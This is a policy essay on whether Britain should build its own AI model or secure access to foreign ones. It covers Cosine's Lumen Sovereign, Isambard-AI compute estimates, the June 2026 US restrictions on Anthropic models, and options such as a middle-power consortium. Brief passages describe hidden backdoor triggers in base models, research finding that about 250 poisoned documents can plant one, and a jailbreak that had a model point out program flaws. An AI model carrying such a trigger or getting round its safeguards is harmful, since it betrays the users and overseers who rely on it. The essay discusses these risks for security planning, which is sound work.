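I think the Council is right that Britain needs a plan as well as more money. The hardware plan says Britain won't try to reproduce every part of the chip supply chain, but Britain has made no equally clear decision about whether it wants its own frontier developer. The Budget package later that month was at most a partial reply to the Council. A sovereignty plan would have to specify which parts of AI Britain is content to buy from abroad, but the Budget instead added a sixth priority to the fund's existing five.

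## Could Britain build a public-private national model?

Britain could train a respectable medium-sized model on Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, for about £100 million including staff and data. It couldn't match the leading American models that way, because the largest of them probably used more than 50 times as much computation as Isambard-AI can do in three months. Whether a smaller model is worth the money depends on what people would use it for and who would pay to replace it a year or two later.

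### Cosine's Lumen Sovereign

The closest thing to a national model so far is Lumen Sovereign, which Cosine announced in June 2026. Cosine is a London start-up that makes AI for programmers whose employers can't send code to a foreign server. The state provides the computing time, large companies help decide what the model should do, and Cosine trains and sells it. According to Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), customers will be able to run it entirely on their own machines, even on "air-gapped" networks, which have no outside connection. About a third of the computing time is for programming, and the rest is for work such as testing cyber defences, investigating money-laundering alerts and coordinating clinical trials.

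The partners include BAE Systems, BT, Lloyds, Thales UK and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Each has signed a memorandum of understanding, which FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) describes as an agreement to take part in the design phase. Partners help Cosine define the model's uses, security requirements and governance standards. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* notes that the memoranda are not contracts. Nothing Cosine has announced obliges a partner to buy the model or pay for its training. The memoranda may still help with sales, since a bank that has helped define the security requirements will probably find it easier to approve the product. However, a signed order would be better evidence of demand.

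The state has given Cosine 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, half the maximum award. Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026) values this at millions of pounds, though at £2 an hour the hours would be worth only £1 million. In return, the Sovereign AI Fund has an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round, according to Tarre's *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026). Neither side has announced that the state will get a copy of the model. The state could reasonably have asked for one, because a copy costs Cosine almost nothing to provide and would protect public services if the company failed.

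Cosine originally promised a model ready for deployment by the end of 2026. On 1 July, Cosine was still designing it and asking the public what it should do, according to the company's *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026). Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* schedules partner testing of early versions for the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch for the first quarter of 2027. In early December, Cosine still described Lumen Sovereign on that page as a "planned" model and gave no test results.

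### Does it start from someone else's weights?

Cosine says it plans to take a "known-good" mixture-of-experts design, "upcycle" it to a larger size and apply "continual pre-training", although The Next Web reported that the company would build the model from scratch.

A developer typically upcycles such a model by copying its experts, the specialised sub-networks, to make a larger set, then continuing pretraining so that the copies learn different things. Copying the experts only makes sense if they have already learned something, so Lumen Sovereign almost certainly starts from existing weights and would fail the originality rule South Korea used in its contest.

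Cosine hasn't named the base model for Lumen Sovereign. It built an earlier product on Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to its *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026). Lumen Sovereign probably has a different base, because Kimi already has about a trillion parameters and Cosine expects to reach that size by enlarging a smaller model.

Nobody can withdraw weights that Cosine has already downloaded, but Cosine may be unable to improve Lumen much until another developer publishes a better base model. Defence customers will also want to know who trained the base model and on what data, because a model can contain a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input, and testers may not find it.

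Training from scratch doesn't completely remove that danger. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied it in a project run partly on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. They found that about 250 planted documents were enough to put a simple trigger into models of several sizes. A British developer that trained on text from the open internet would face the same problem, though it could at least search its own training data for planted documents.

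### How large a model could Isambard-AI train?

Developers measure training in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Each of Isambard-AI's chips can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run project might get 40% of that. One million GPU hours, the most that Britain offers a start-up, then provides:

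1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations

A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule counts only the active parameters, which are those used for a given token. Pretraining a model with 30 billion active parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes 6 × 30 billion × 8 trillion operations, which is also about 1.4 × 10²⁴. The largest British award would therefore just cover one pretraining run for a useful medium-sized model, with nothing left for experiments or further training.

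Running all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips for 90 days would provide about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 28 trillion tokens. That is about five times the compute DeepSeek needed to pretrain the model underlying R1.

The assumption of 40% utilisation may be optimistic. Switzerland used about 6 million GPU hours on the same kind of chip to train the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 29% of what the chips could have done in that time. At that rate, Isambard-AI would perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

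The same arithmetic supports the view that Cosine isn't training its model from scratch. Its 500,000 GPU hours provide about 7 × 10²³ operations. Even if Cosine used them all for pretraining, its planned model, with 49.2 billion active parameters, could process only about 2.4 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as Apertus used.

The research organisation Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computation behind a leading model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data, which publishes the estimates. That is 56 times what Isambard-AI could do in 90 days. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer discloses nothing, Epoch has to infer the figure from evidence such as the number of chips and how long they ran. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

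The gap with Anthropic seems to be much smaller. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including training after pretraining. Another forum member pointed out that this covers most, but not all, of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so the most capable may have used more.

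| Training run | Operations | Time on all of Isambard-AI, at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine's 500,000 GPU hours | 7 × 10²³ | 4 days |
| Largest British award, 1 million GPU hours | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 days |
| Apertus, larger version | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 weeks |
| Isambard-AI for 90 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 90 days |
| Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | 10²⁶ | 18 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Nearly 14 years |

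I think Anthropic's figure is the more useful comparison for Britain. It suggests that a developer with excellent methods can make a very good model with only about six times the computation that Isambard-AI could do in 90 days. Britain could get that much computing power if it wanted to. The methods would be harder to get, because Anthropic's staff learned them through years of experiments and mostly haven't published them.

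### Staff, data and failed runs

The final training run is often a small part of the total cost. Developers first train many smaller models to test their ideas, and large runs sometimes fail and have to restart. The table gives an illustrative budget for a model that uses Isambard-AI for 90 days. The staff numbers and the allowance for experiments are assumptions, and a real project could differ a lot.

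| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 11.8 million GPU hours at £2 each | £24 million |
| Experiments and failed runs | As much computing again | £24 million |
| Staff | 80 people for 18 months at £250,000 a year each | £30 million |
| Data | Roughly what South Korea spent on data for its teams to share | £35 million |
| Total | | £113 million |

Others have spent less. Motif needed only about $15 million of compute. The information company Thomson Reuters developed its Thomson model for $40 million, according to Silverman's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. Silverman says the model rivals the big general models, though he was writing for Imperial College London, whose researchers helped develop it. Thomson Reuters already owned a huge collection of legal text, which a public project would have to license or do without.

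The state already owns Isambard-AI, so it wouldn't have to pay £48 million for the computing, but other users would lose time on the machine. A 90-day run would use as much computing time as almost 12 full start-up awards, and the experiments would take as much again. The AI Security Institute also uses the machine, so ministers would have to protect its share or accept less safety research.

Serving users could eventually cost more than training. Reading or generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Suppose a million public servants each use 50,000 tokens a day, mostly during working hours, on a model with 30 billion active parameters. If the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, which is plausible, the service needs about 1,000 of them, at around £18 million a year. An AI agent that works for hours on its own can easily use a million tokens a day. If each public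 servant ran one, the service would need about 20,000 chips, nearly four times as many as Isambard-AI has.

### The case for a British frontier model

A general frontier model has the most obvious appeal. If Britain lost access to the best American models, nothing less would fully replace them for cyber defence or scientific research. Building one would also train a few hundred people to do work that hardly anyone in the country outside DeepMind has done.

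The supply of chips need not rule out a national model. The University of Bristol reports that the cloud company Nebius has committed roughly £1.7 billion to expand its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough for about 45,000 chips, eight times as many as Isambard-AI has. BT and the British company Nscale are also building data centres on three BT sites. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million GPU hours and cost £140 million at £2 an hour. At the same price, matching GPT-6 Astra would cost £1.3 billion. Newer chips should lower both costs.

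South Korea, with $3.5 billion and several experienced developers, still considers parity with the richest American companies unrealistic. Outside DeepMind, Britain has less experience than South Korea, and it would have to spend at least as much. Even then, it should expect its first model to perform more like a good Chinese open-weight model than the latest Claude.

### A medium-sized model from the Turing Institute

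In November 2026, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, proposed a medium-sized open-weight model, with a first version in late 2027. Building one is the cheapest way to create a team that can pretrain a model from scratch. Because the weights would be open, any hospital, ministry or start-up could keep a copy. Motif's result suggests a small team could build the model, and Isambard-AI is large enough to train it.

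*UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) summarises an earlier report in which CETaS argued that future breakthroughs are unlikely to come from scale alone, and that Britain should prepare for hybrid systems and specialised models as well as larger ones. The argument is partly convincing. DeepSeek and Motif achieved a lot with modest computing power, but the leading developers can adopt the same efficient methods and apply them with far more chips.

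The Institute's new head, George Williamson, told the Guardian in October that the Institute couldn't match the budgets of the big laboratories but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) notes that the government, the Institute's main funder, had demanded a change of direction, and that Williamson has made national resilience its main focus. A national model would suit that focus very well, which is a reason to have someone outside the Institute check the plan. The Institute is also a partner in Lumen Sovereign, so it should be able to explain why Britain needs a national model as well.

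Timing is a problem because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest models now use 56 times as much computation as a 90-day run on Isambard-AI. If that growth continues, the largest models of late 2027 will have used 300 to 400 times as much. The public supercomputer that ministers promised in June 2026 could narrow the gap if it opens in time.

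### An open-source laboratory

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, argues in *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) that Britain shouldn't train a rival to ChatGPT. It says that developing frontier models takes too much capital and that Britain would get more for its money by adapting models that others publish.

Its proposed laboratory would fine-tune open-weight models, training them a little further on specialised data such as medical records. It would also distil them, training small models to imitate large ones. Departments could share its software for testing models and making them safe to use, instead of each building their own. The laboratory would grow out of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, an existing government team, with a small permanent staff and visiting fellows from the open-source community. It would report to the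 AI minister or to the chief AI officer in Downing Street.

The strongest argument for the laboratory is that good open-weight models already exist. Cohere has released Command A+ under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. Ukraine based its national language model on Google's Gemma, and a Ukrainian contributor to a longer report by the Tony Blair Institute argues that a country is sovereign if it owns the adaptation layer. Leaving aside computing, a laboratory with 50 staff at £150,000 each would cost £7.5 million a year, so Britain could run it for about 15 years for the price of one medium-sized model.

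The weakness is that Britain would depend on developers in California, Hangzhou or Toronto for new models. These developers publish weights when it suits them commercially, and they can stop. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that open models are unlikely ever to overtake the best closed ones, but it doesn't say what its laboratory would do if nobody published a good open model for two years. Ukraine's adaptation layer would also be worth much less if Google stopped releasing new Gemma models.

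### Could a hospital keep working after a cut-off?

A British hospital might use AI to read referral letters and flag patients who may need urgent cancer treatment. If a foreign government ordered its AI developers to stop serving British customers, as the United States briefly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, the hospital would need three things to keep using the system: the model's weights on machines under British control, engineers who can maintain the system, and a legal right to use it.

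The hospital would probably do best with a small adapted model from the open-source laboratory. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 30 gigabytes and fits on a single AI chip, and the hospital could afford a second machine as a backup. Lumen Sovereign is meant to have a trillion parameters, which need about 1,000 gigabytes. That would almost fill a server with eight of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte chips, before counting the memory needed to process the patients' letters, and few hospitals would buy several such servers for this task.

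The medium-sized national model would also pass the test, either on a small server or in a distilled version. But it would have no real advantage for the hospital unless it read letters better than the models anyone could already download. The frontier model would pass only if it ran in a British-controlled data centre with spare capacity. It would do the job very well but cost much more.

Lumen Sovereign would keep working too, if the hospital had already installed it. Cosine's finances may be a bigger risk to the hospital than American export controls, because the company had raised just $8 million by June, according to The Next Web. The hospital's contract should therefore let it keep and maintain the model if Cosine goes bankrupt.

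Cyber defence is a much harder test, because defenders need a model that finds weaknesses before an attacker's model does. Open-weight models are now good enough to matter here. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The open-source laboratory could adapt a model like that for British defenders immediately, whereas the first version of the CETaS model is a year away and might well be worse.

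However, the armed forces may refuse to run a Chinese model on sensitive networks, and I think they would be right to be cautious. This is the best practical argument for Britain training its own model. Officials could inspect its training data and records from the beginning, which they can't do with GLM or Kimi. A Canadian or French model might be an acceptable compromise, and would be much cheaper than training one from scratch.

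### Who pays for the next one?

How quickly a model ages depends on its job. The hospital's system could stay useful for several years, because referral letters don't change much and software can supply it with current medical guidelines. A cyber defence model could be dangerously out of date within months. A general assistant probably falls in between. It will still work after two years, but staff will know that a better one is available elsewhere and may switch to it.

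Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history. The next national model will therefore be cheaper to build if it only has to equal the last one, but foreign developers will soon be selling or giving away something just as good.

Cosine hopes that its customers will pay for the next version, which is possible because enlarging an existing model is cheap. Five times its present computing allocation would cost about £5 million at £2 an hour, so five customers paying £1 million a year each could cover the computing, though not the staff. Their payments would also show that the model was useful, so the state has good reason to let Cosine try before funding something larger.

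Taxpayers would have to fund each new version of a free national model, as they do with Apertus in Switzerland. At £113 million every 18 months, the cost would be about £75 million a year, more than the £60 million that the October 2026 Budget added to the Sovereign AI Fund. If ministers pay for only one version, the team will probably disperse afterwards, and Britain will lose the skills that were the main reason for training a model at home.

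The open-source laboratory would be a sensible place to start, because its tests would show whether Britain needed its own model. Before paying for one, ministers could require a smaller trial model to beat the best downloadable models of its size on a few important public tasks. If it failed, the national model would be justified only as a training programme and as insurance in case foreign developers stopped publishing their weights. That might still be worth £75 million a year, but ministers should tell taxpayers that the money is for training and insurance.

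## Does Britain need its own developer, or is assured access enough?

Britain's best reason to pay for its own AI developer is that it could lose access to American models. In June 2026 it lost access to two of them for 18 days. The cheaper alternative is assured access, meaning reliable use of models made abroad, secured by contract, treaty, bargaining power or locally held copies. Assured access is probably enough for price rises and short interruptions. It is much weaker against an interruption lasting years, because a developer friendly to Britain, though not necessarily British, would have to keep training new models.

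### The American restrictions of June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Who pulls the plug* (2026). A sister model, Mythos 5, had weaker safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that its other models would stay available and that officials had given no details of their concern.

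Anthropic believed the officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised it with the administration. The jailbreak involved having Fable read a program and point out its flaws, which Anthropic said other public models would do anyway.

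Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to Donald Trump told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of that, and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials were more likely to lift the controls for every country at once. Officials lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. From 26 June the US government let a group of trusted American organisations use it. In early July Anthropic was still working on access for foreign partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

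OpenAI accepted a milder restriction. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners, though Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department cleared the models on 8 July after further tests, and OpenAI released them the next day, according to The Digital Sovereignty Brief (2026), a newsletter about British dependence on foreign technology.

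### What British users lost

British users lost less than some reports suggested. The Next Web says that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and suddenly lost access to it. But the model had been public for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it, and they could return to an older Claude model. Almost nobody had GPT-5.6 yet, and most British companies got it 13 days after the approved partners.

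The damage to security work was probably greater. Cyber defenders in allied countries had to stop using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their systems. Coleman and Lawrence point out in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that the AI Security Institute, which had tested both models before their release, also lost access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence, because drones and counter-drone systems now use the most capable models.

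The way the cut-off happened matters more than how long it lasted. Britain had almost no warning. One peer said that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of a House of Lords exchange on 16 June. Britain's closeness to Washington did not earn it an exemption either.

Export controls had never before restricted a live AI service, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski. Some export lawyers doubt that the US Commerce Department has the power to impose such a restriction, since customers use a model remotely and nobody ships it abroad. They may be right, but a British company that loses access to a model can't wait for an American court to decide.

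### The Commons committee's report

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, while GPT-5.6 was still restricted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*, the MPs wanted ministers to ensure that Britain couldn't lose key technologies "at the whim of a foreign government". The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, gave the better-known warning that without a realistic plan Britain risked having its access "cut off at the whim of its partners", as Saran (2026) reports in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

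The committee had spent over a year on the inquiry, but its case studies were health, quantum technology and space, so its conclusion about AI relied heavily on the previous month's events. Those events are weak evidence of how often cut-offs will occur, but they were enough to disprove the assumption that an alliance guarantees access.

The government had refused to list the capabilities it wanted to keep under British control, arguing that a list would help hostile states. The committee replied that secrecy probably hides little from Russia and China but leaves British companies guessing what the state will buy. It also criticised the existing "own-collaborate-access" framework, under which ministers decide whether to own a technology, develop it with allies or only secure access to it. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) traces the framework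 to the previous Conservative government. Onwurah told the Commons that it was useful but too general to guide decisions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

Ministers gave two different answers within a month. In the Lords on 16 June, a minister said sovereignty was "not just about controlling AI models" and described it as leverage over parts of the supply chain. On 8 July Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told the committee that she would like sovereign capability in several parts of the stack, including frontier models, chips and compute. The government can't seriously pursue both policies with a £500 million fund.

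### How a foreign company could disable British servers

In the week of the committee's report, Oxford researchers told MPs that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% of the world total. The 4% includes all capacity on British soil, whoever owns it, while the 0.1% includes only what Britain could keep using if foreign companies or governments objected. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) gives neither the counting method nor the exact test of control, so 0.1% is best treated as a rough figure.

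Other evidence suggests that the figures are about right. A year earlier, the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) put Britain at about 3% of the world's computing power, though much of that wasn't suited to AI. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would be 0.1% of the world total if that total were 5.4 million. It is probably several times larger, so Isambard-AI alone wouldn't reach 0.1%, and the researchers presumably counted other machines too.

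Britain could control a smaller share of its data centres even as it builds more. A study by Maria Savona for the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, reported in the Digital Sovereignty Brief, found about 2 gigawatts of data centres operating in Britain at the end of 2025 and nearly 11 gigawatts more announced or permitted. Ten groups held roughly three-fifths of the operating capacity, and most of the owners were global companies.

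The weak point is the control plane, the software through which a cloud company runs its machines. Suppose a British bank rents chips from an American company in a London data centre. The bank sends its requests to the control plane, which checks the bank's account, finds free machines, starts them and releases the keys to the bank's encrypted data. If the company closes the account, the machines will still have power, but the bank won't be able to use them. Programs already running may continue until they need to restart or renew a key.

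Ministers could take over the building and its servers, but they wouldn't have the operator's software or keys. Engineers could probably wipe the machines and install new software, but that might take weeks or months and wouldn't recover the data.

The government has sometimes missed this point. In April 2026 Narayan answered a question about American laws that reach cloud companies abroad. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly, said that such companies have no "sovereign authority" and must obey British law. But they must also obey American law, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The Government Digital Service was more realistic in July, when it asked the cloud industry for at least two full-scale regions under British jurisdiction, with systems that keep working when global connections are limited.

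### Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. Nscale would build data centres, including one in North Tyneside, and OpenAI would rent Nvidia chips there to run its models for British customers. OpenAI spoke of 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. The UK government said the surrounding AI Growth Zone could bring the North East billions of pounds of investment.

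OpenAI withdrew from the project in April 2026. The Digital Sovereignty Brief summarises a *Guardian* investigation which found that about £20 billion of the project's £30 billion headline figure was only "potential". Official records suggested that the organisers had put it together hurriedly before a political announcement.

Even a finished Stargate UK would have given Britain little control over the models it ran. Nscale would have owned the building, but OpenAI would have held the models' parameters and decided who could use them. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at its government's request, the servers in North Tyneside would have kept running an older model. British ownership of the site would still have helped if OpenAI had left after it opened, because Nscale could have rented the chips to someone else, whereas an American cloud company could have left them idle.

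### A British developer

Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords in June that the United States would restrict its models again and that Britain should train its own. He wanted the institute to lead a team to do this for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using data from the BBC and the Met Office. Only a British developer would put the model, the training records and the people who could make the next version under British law.

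Nuclear weapons are a precedent for this argument. British and American scientists worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946. Britain then built its own weapons, and the United States resumed cooperation in 1958, within a year of Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test. A good British model might likewise persuade Washington that it gained little by withholding American ones. But a model that took Britain as long to build as its nuclear weapons did would be many generations behind, whereas a bomb stays useful for decades.

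Cost is the main objection. The Tony Blair Institute expects that by 2030 fewer than five countries will be able to train and run the most advanced models, and the medium-sized model that Britain could train for about £100 million would be a poor substitute for Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain would do more good by spending the money on basic security. The AI-assisted attacks documented so far exploited old weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which organisations can fix without AI.

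A British developer would also need foreign chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. Chips designed in Britain, such as Fractile's, also need a foreign factory. But an embargo on chips would do harm more slowly than an embargo on models, because the chips a developer already has will work for years. The developer could keep serving customers while it fell behind in training.

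The developer would have to stay British too. Tom Darling, of the campaign group the New Contract, says that more than a third of the companies backed by the Sovereign AI Fund are American-owned, and that the government attached no conditions to stop them moving abroad or selling to an American firm. The Digital Sovereignty Brief advises caution until someone independent has examined the disclosures Darling relies on. If he is right, Britain may be funding companies that the US government could control as easily as it controlled Anthropic.

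### Promises from foreign laboratories

Britain already has written understandings with the leading laboratories. In October 2025 Lord Vallance, then a minister, said that memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere would "ensure resilient access" to their models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which dates from February, records a "shared intention" to work together on the opportunities of advanced AI.

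The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) is more specific. It promises British scientists priority access to several research tools and gives the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to frontier models. Elsewhere the wording is weaker. The company "may offer" engineers to government departments and will "explore" a version of its Gemini models for them.

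The DeepMind memorandum lasts 36 months, creates no financial commitments and isn't legally binding. The other party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, even though DeepMind's headquarters are in London. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and also not legally binding.

These agreements cost Britain almost nothing, and the companies have commercial reasons to honour them. They probably helped the AI Security Institute test Mythos and Fable before their release. But a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had, for the first time, left the institute out of its pre-release tests of a model.

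A binding contract would make that harder, but it wouldn't have helped in June, because an American company can't promise to disobey its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate guarantees with each other. Britain and the United States have already signed a general technology agreement, the Tech Prosperity Deal, but it is reportedly on hold. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* for the deal describes the two countries as each other's "most trusted security and defense partners". A treaty on AI access would be better if it required notice before any restriction and treated British public bodies like American ones. But an American president who had called a model a security threat might ignore it.

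Their other suggestion is for Britain to pay a laboratory to install a frontier model on British-controlled machines, where no one in Washington could switch it off. This is the strongest form of assured access because a hospital or ministry using the model could keep working during a cut-off. However, laboratories guard their models' parameters closely, since a thief could run a stolen copy for any purpose. The US government might also refuse to let the parameters leave the country. Britain would have to prove that its data centres were as secure as the laboratory's own, and it would need a new copy every few months.

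### Bargaining power

Callum Coleman and Ed Lawrence argue that Britain should make itself too useful to be cut off from advanced AI. They want it to have guaranteed long-term access by the end of this parliament. They were writing for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, about the AI taskforce that Andy Burnham set up under Lord Vallance.

Their most concrete proposal is "compute for access". American developers are short of sites, power and public tolerance for new data centres. Britain would offer them favourable terms to build here, and in return they would guarantee access to their models. If Washington imposed another restriction, the developers would have money invested in Britain and a contractual reason to lobby against it.

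Coleman and Lawrence also want Britain to supply technology that could verify an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each side would need to know that the other wasn't secretly training new models. Coleman and Lawrence suggest that the state buy such equipment from British firms like Amodo, in Sheffield.

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) makes a similar argument with more emphasis on allies. It advises Britain to build enough computing capacity under its own control to run essential models, and to share any surplus with start-ups, universities and other middle powers. It also counts NHS data and the AI Security Institute among Britain's strengths.

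Leverage is attractive because Britain could get the world's best models without paying to train them. But the evidence from 2026 isn't encouraging. Coleman and Lawrence call safety expertise Britain's main strategic leverage, yet the June controls cut off the AI Security Institute along with everyone else. OpenAI gave up Stargate UK even though it supposedly needed sites. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because of slower grid connections. Britain would have to make up that difference before hosting data centres gave it any bargaining power.

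Leverage also works only if the other side believes Britain would use it. Washington would have reason to doubt a threat to close American data centres, because closing them would disrupt British customers too. Britain has nothing nearly as hard to replace as the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those, and the Netherlands still restricted exports to China under American pressure.

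### A consortium of middle powers

The Oxford researchers propose that Britain join Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in building frontier AI together, on the model of CERN or Airbus. No middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone, but the five together have more money, researchers and electricity. They would also have more bargaining power than Britain has by itself, because South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need and Japan makes essential materials and equipment for chip factories. If the Netherlands joined as well, the United States would have good reason not to deny the group chips.

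Cost would be a problem even for a group of countries. South Korea's frontier project, Japan's reported plan for a new AI company, Canada's investment in Cohere and Britain's original Sovereign AI Fund total roughly $12 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised about 20 times as much by April 2026. If the five governments pooled $12 billion and paid in proportion to the size of their economies, much as CERN's members do, Britain would owe about a quarter. Its share would be over £2 billion, more than four times what it first gave the Sovereign AI Fund.

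Each government would also want the data centre and the jobs. The cheapest site would probably be in France or Canada, which have plenty of low-carbon electricity, so British taxpayers would be paying for a machine abroad. The location matters less than it did for CERN, though, because a trained model is easy to copy. Every member could keep the full parameters at home and run the model whatever the host did, although the host would still control the training of the next one.

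Speed may be the hardest problem for an international AI consortium. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. A physics project could tolerate that delay, but an AI consortium that spent two years negotiating a treaty would start with an obsolete plan. Airbus was a company and could act faster, but it still took about a decade to win a significant market share.

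The members would have to agree on who controls the model, whether armies could use it, whether to publish its parameters and who could veto a release. Britain has already had a bad experience with shared control. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe paid for the Galileo satellite system because it feared that the United States might deny it GPS. Britain helped to fund Galileo but lost access to its encrypted government signal when it left the EU. A consortium agreement would need to specify what a departing member could keep.

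France, Canada and South Korea also have their own developers and may not want to fund a rival. Britain could avoid this problem with a smaller arrangement, offering Cohere money or contracts in return for a copy of each new model. Germany got special rights in Cohere for one euro. In April 2026 Kendall announced plans to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). That work is on testing models, but it gives the four governments a reason to meet.

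### Downloaded models as a fallback

Britain can prepare a fallback before choosing any of these options. A department can download an open-weight model now, test it on real work and practise switching to it. Coleman and Lawrence recommend that critical public systems be able to move between suppliers and, if necessary, onto models that run in Britain.

Switching from Claude to another model needs preparation because prompts that work well with Claude may work badly with its replacement, and staff will discover this only during the switch unless someone tests them beforehand. The department also needs chips it can use immediately. Basic AI assistance for a million public servants would take less than a fifth of Isambard-AI's capacity, though this would displace researchers.

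Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders who opposed the June controls argued that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance over rivals such as China's Kimi 2.7, which anyone could still download. Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain shouldn't rely on Chinese models, "for obvious reasons". China can't withdraw a model that has already been downloaded, but the model may have hidden flaws, and Chinese developers may stop publishing new models.

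The United States has reportedly considered restricting Americans' use of Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if it asked its allies to do the same, the US government would control Britain's access to both American models, its main supply, and Chinese open models, its fallback. Britain should therefore also keep copies of models from friendly countries, such as Cohere's Command A+ and South Korea's Motif 3, even if they are somewhat worse.

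### Which threats does each answer cover?

| Answer | Price rise | Cut-off of a few weeks | Cut-off of several years | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British developer | Helps if its model is a real substitute | Works for tasks its model can do | Works, but slows without new foreign chips | Works if its chips are in Britain |
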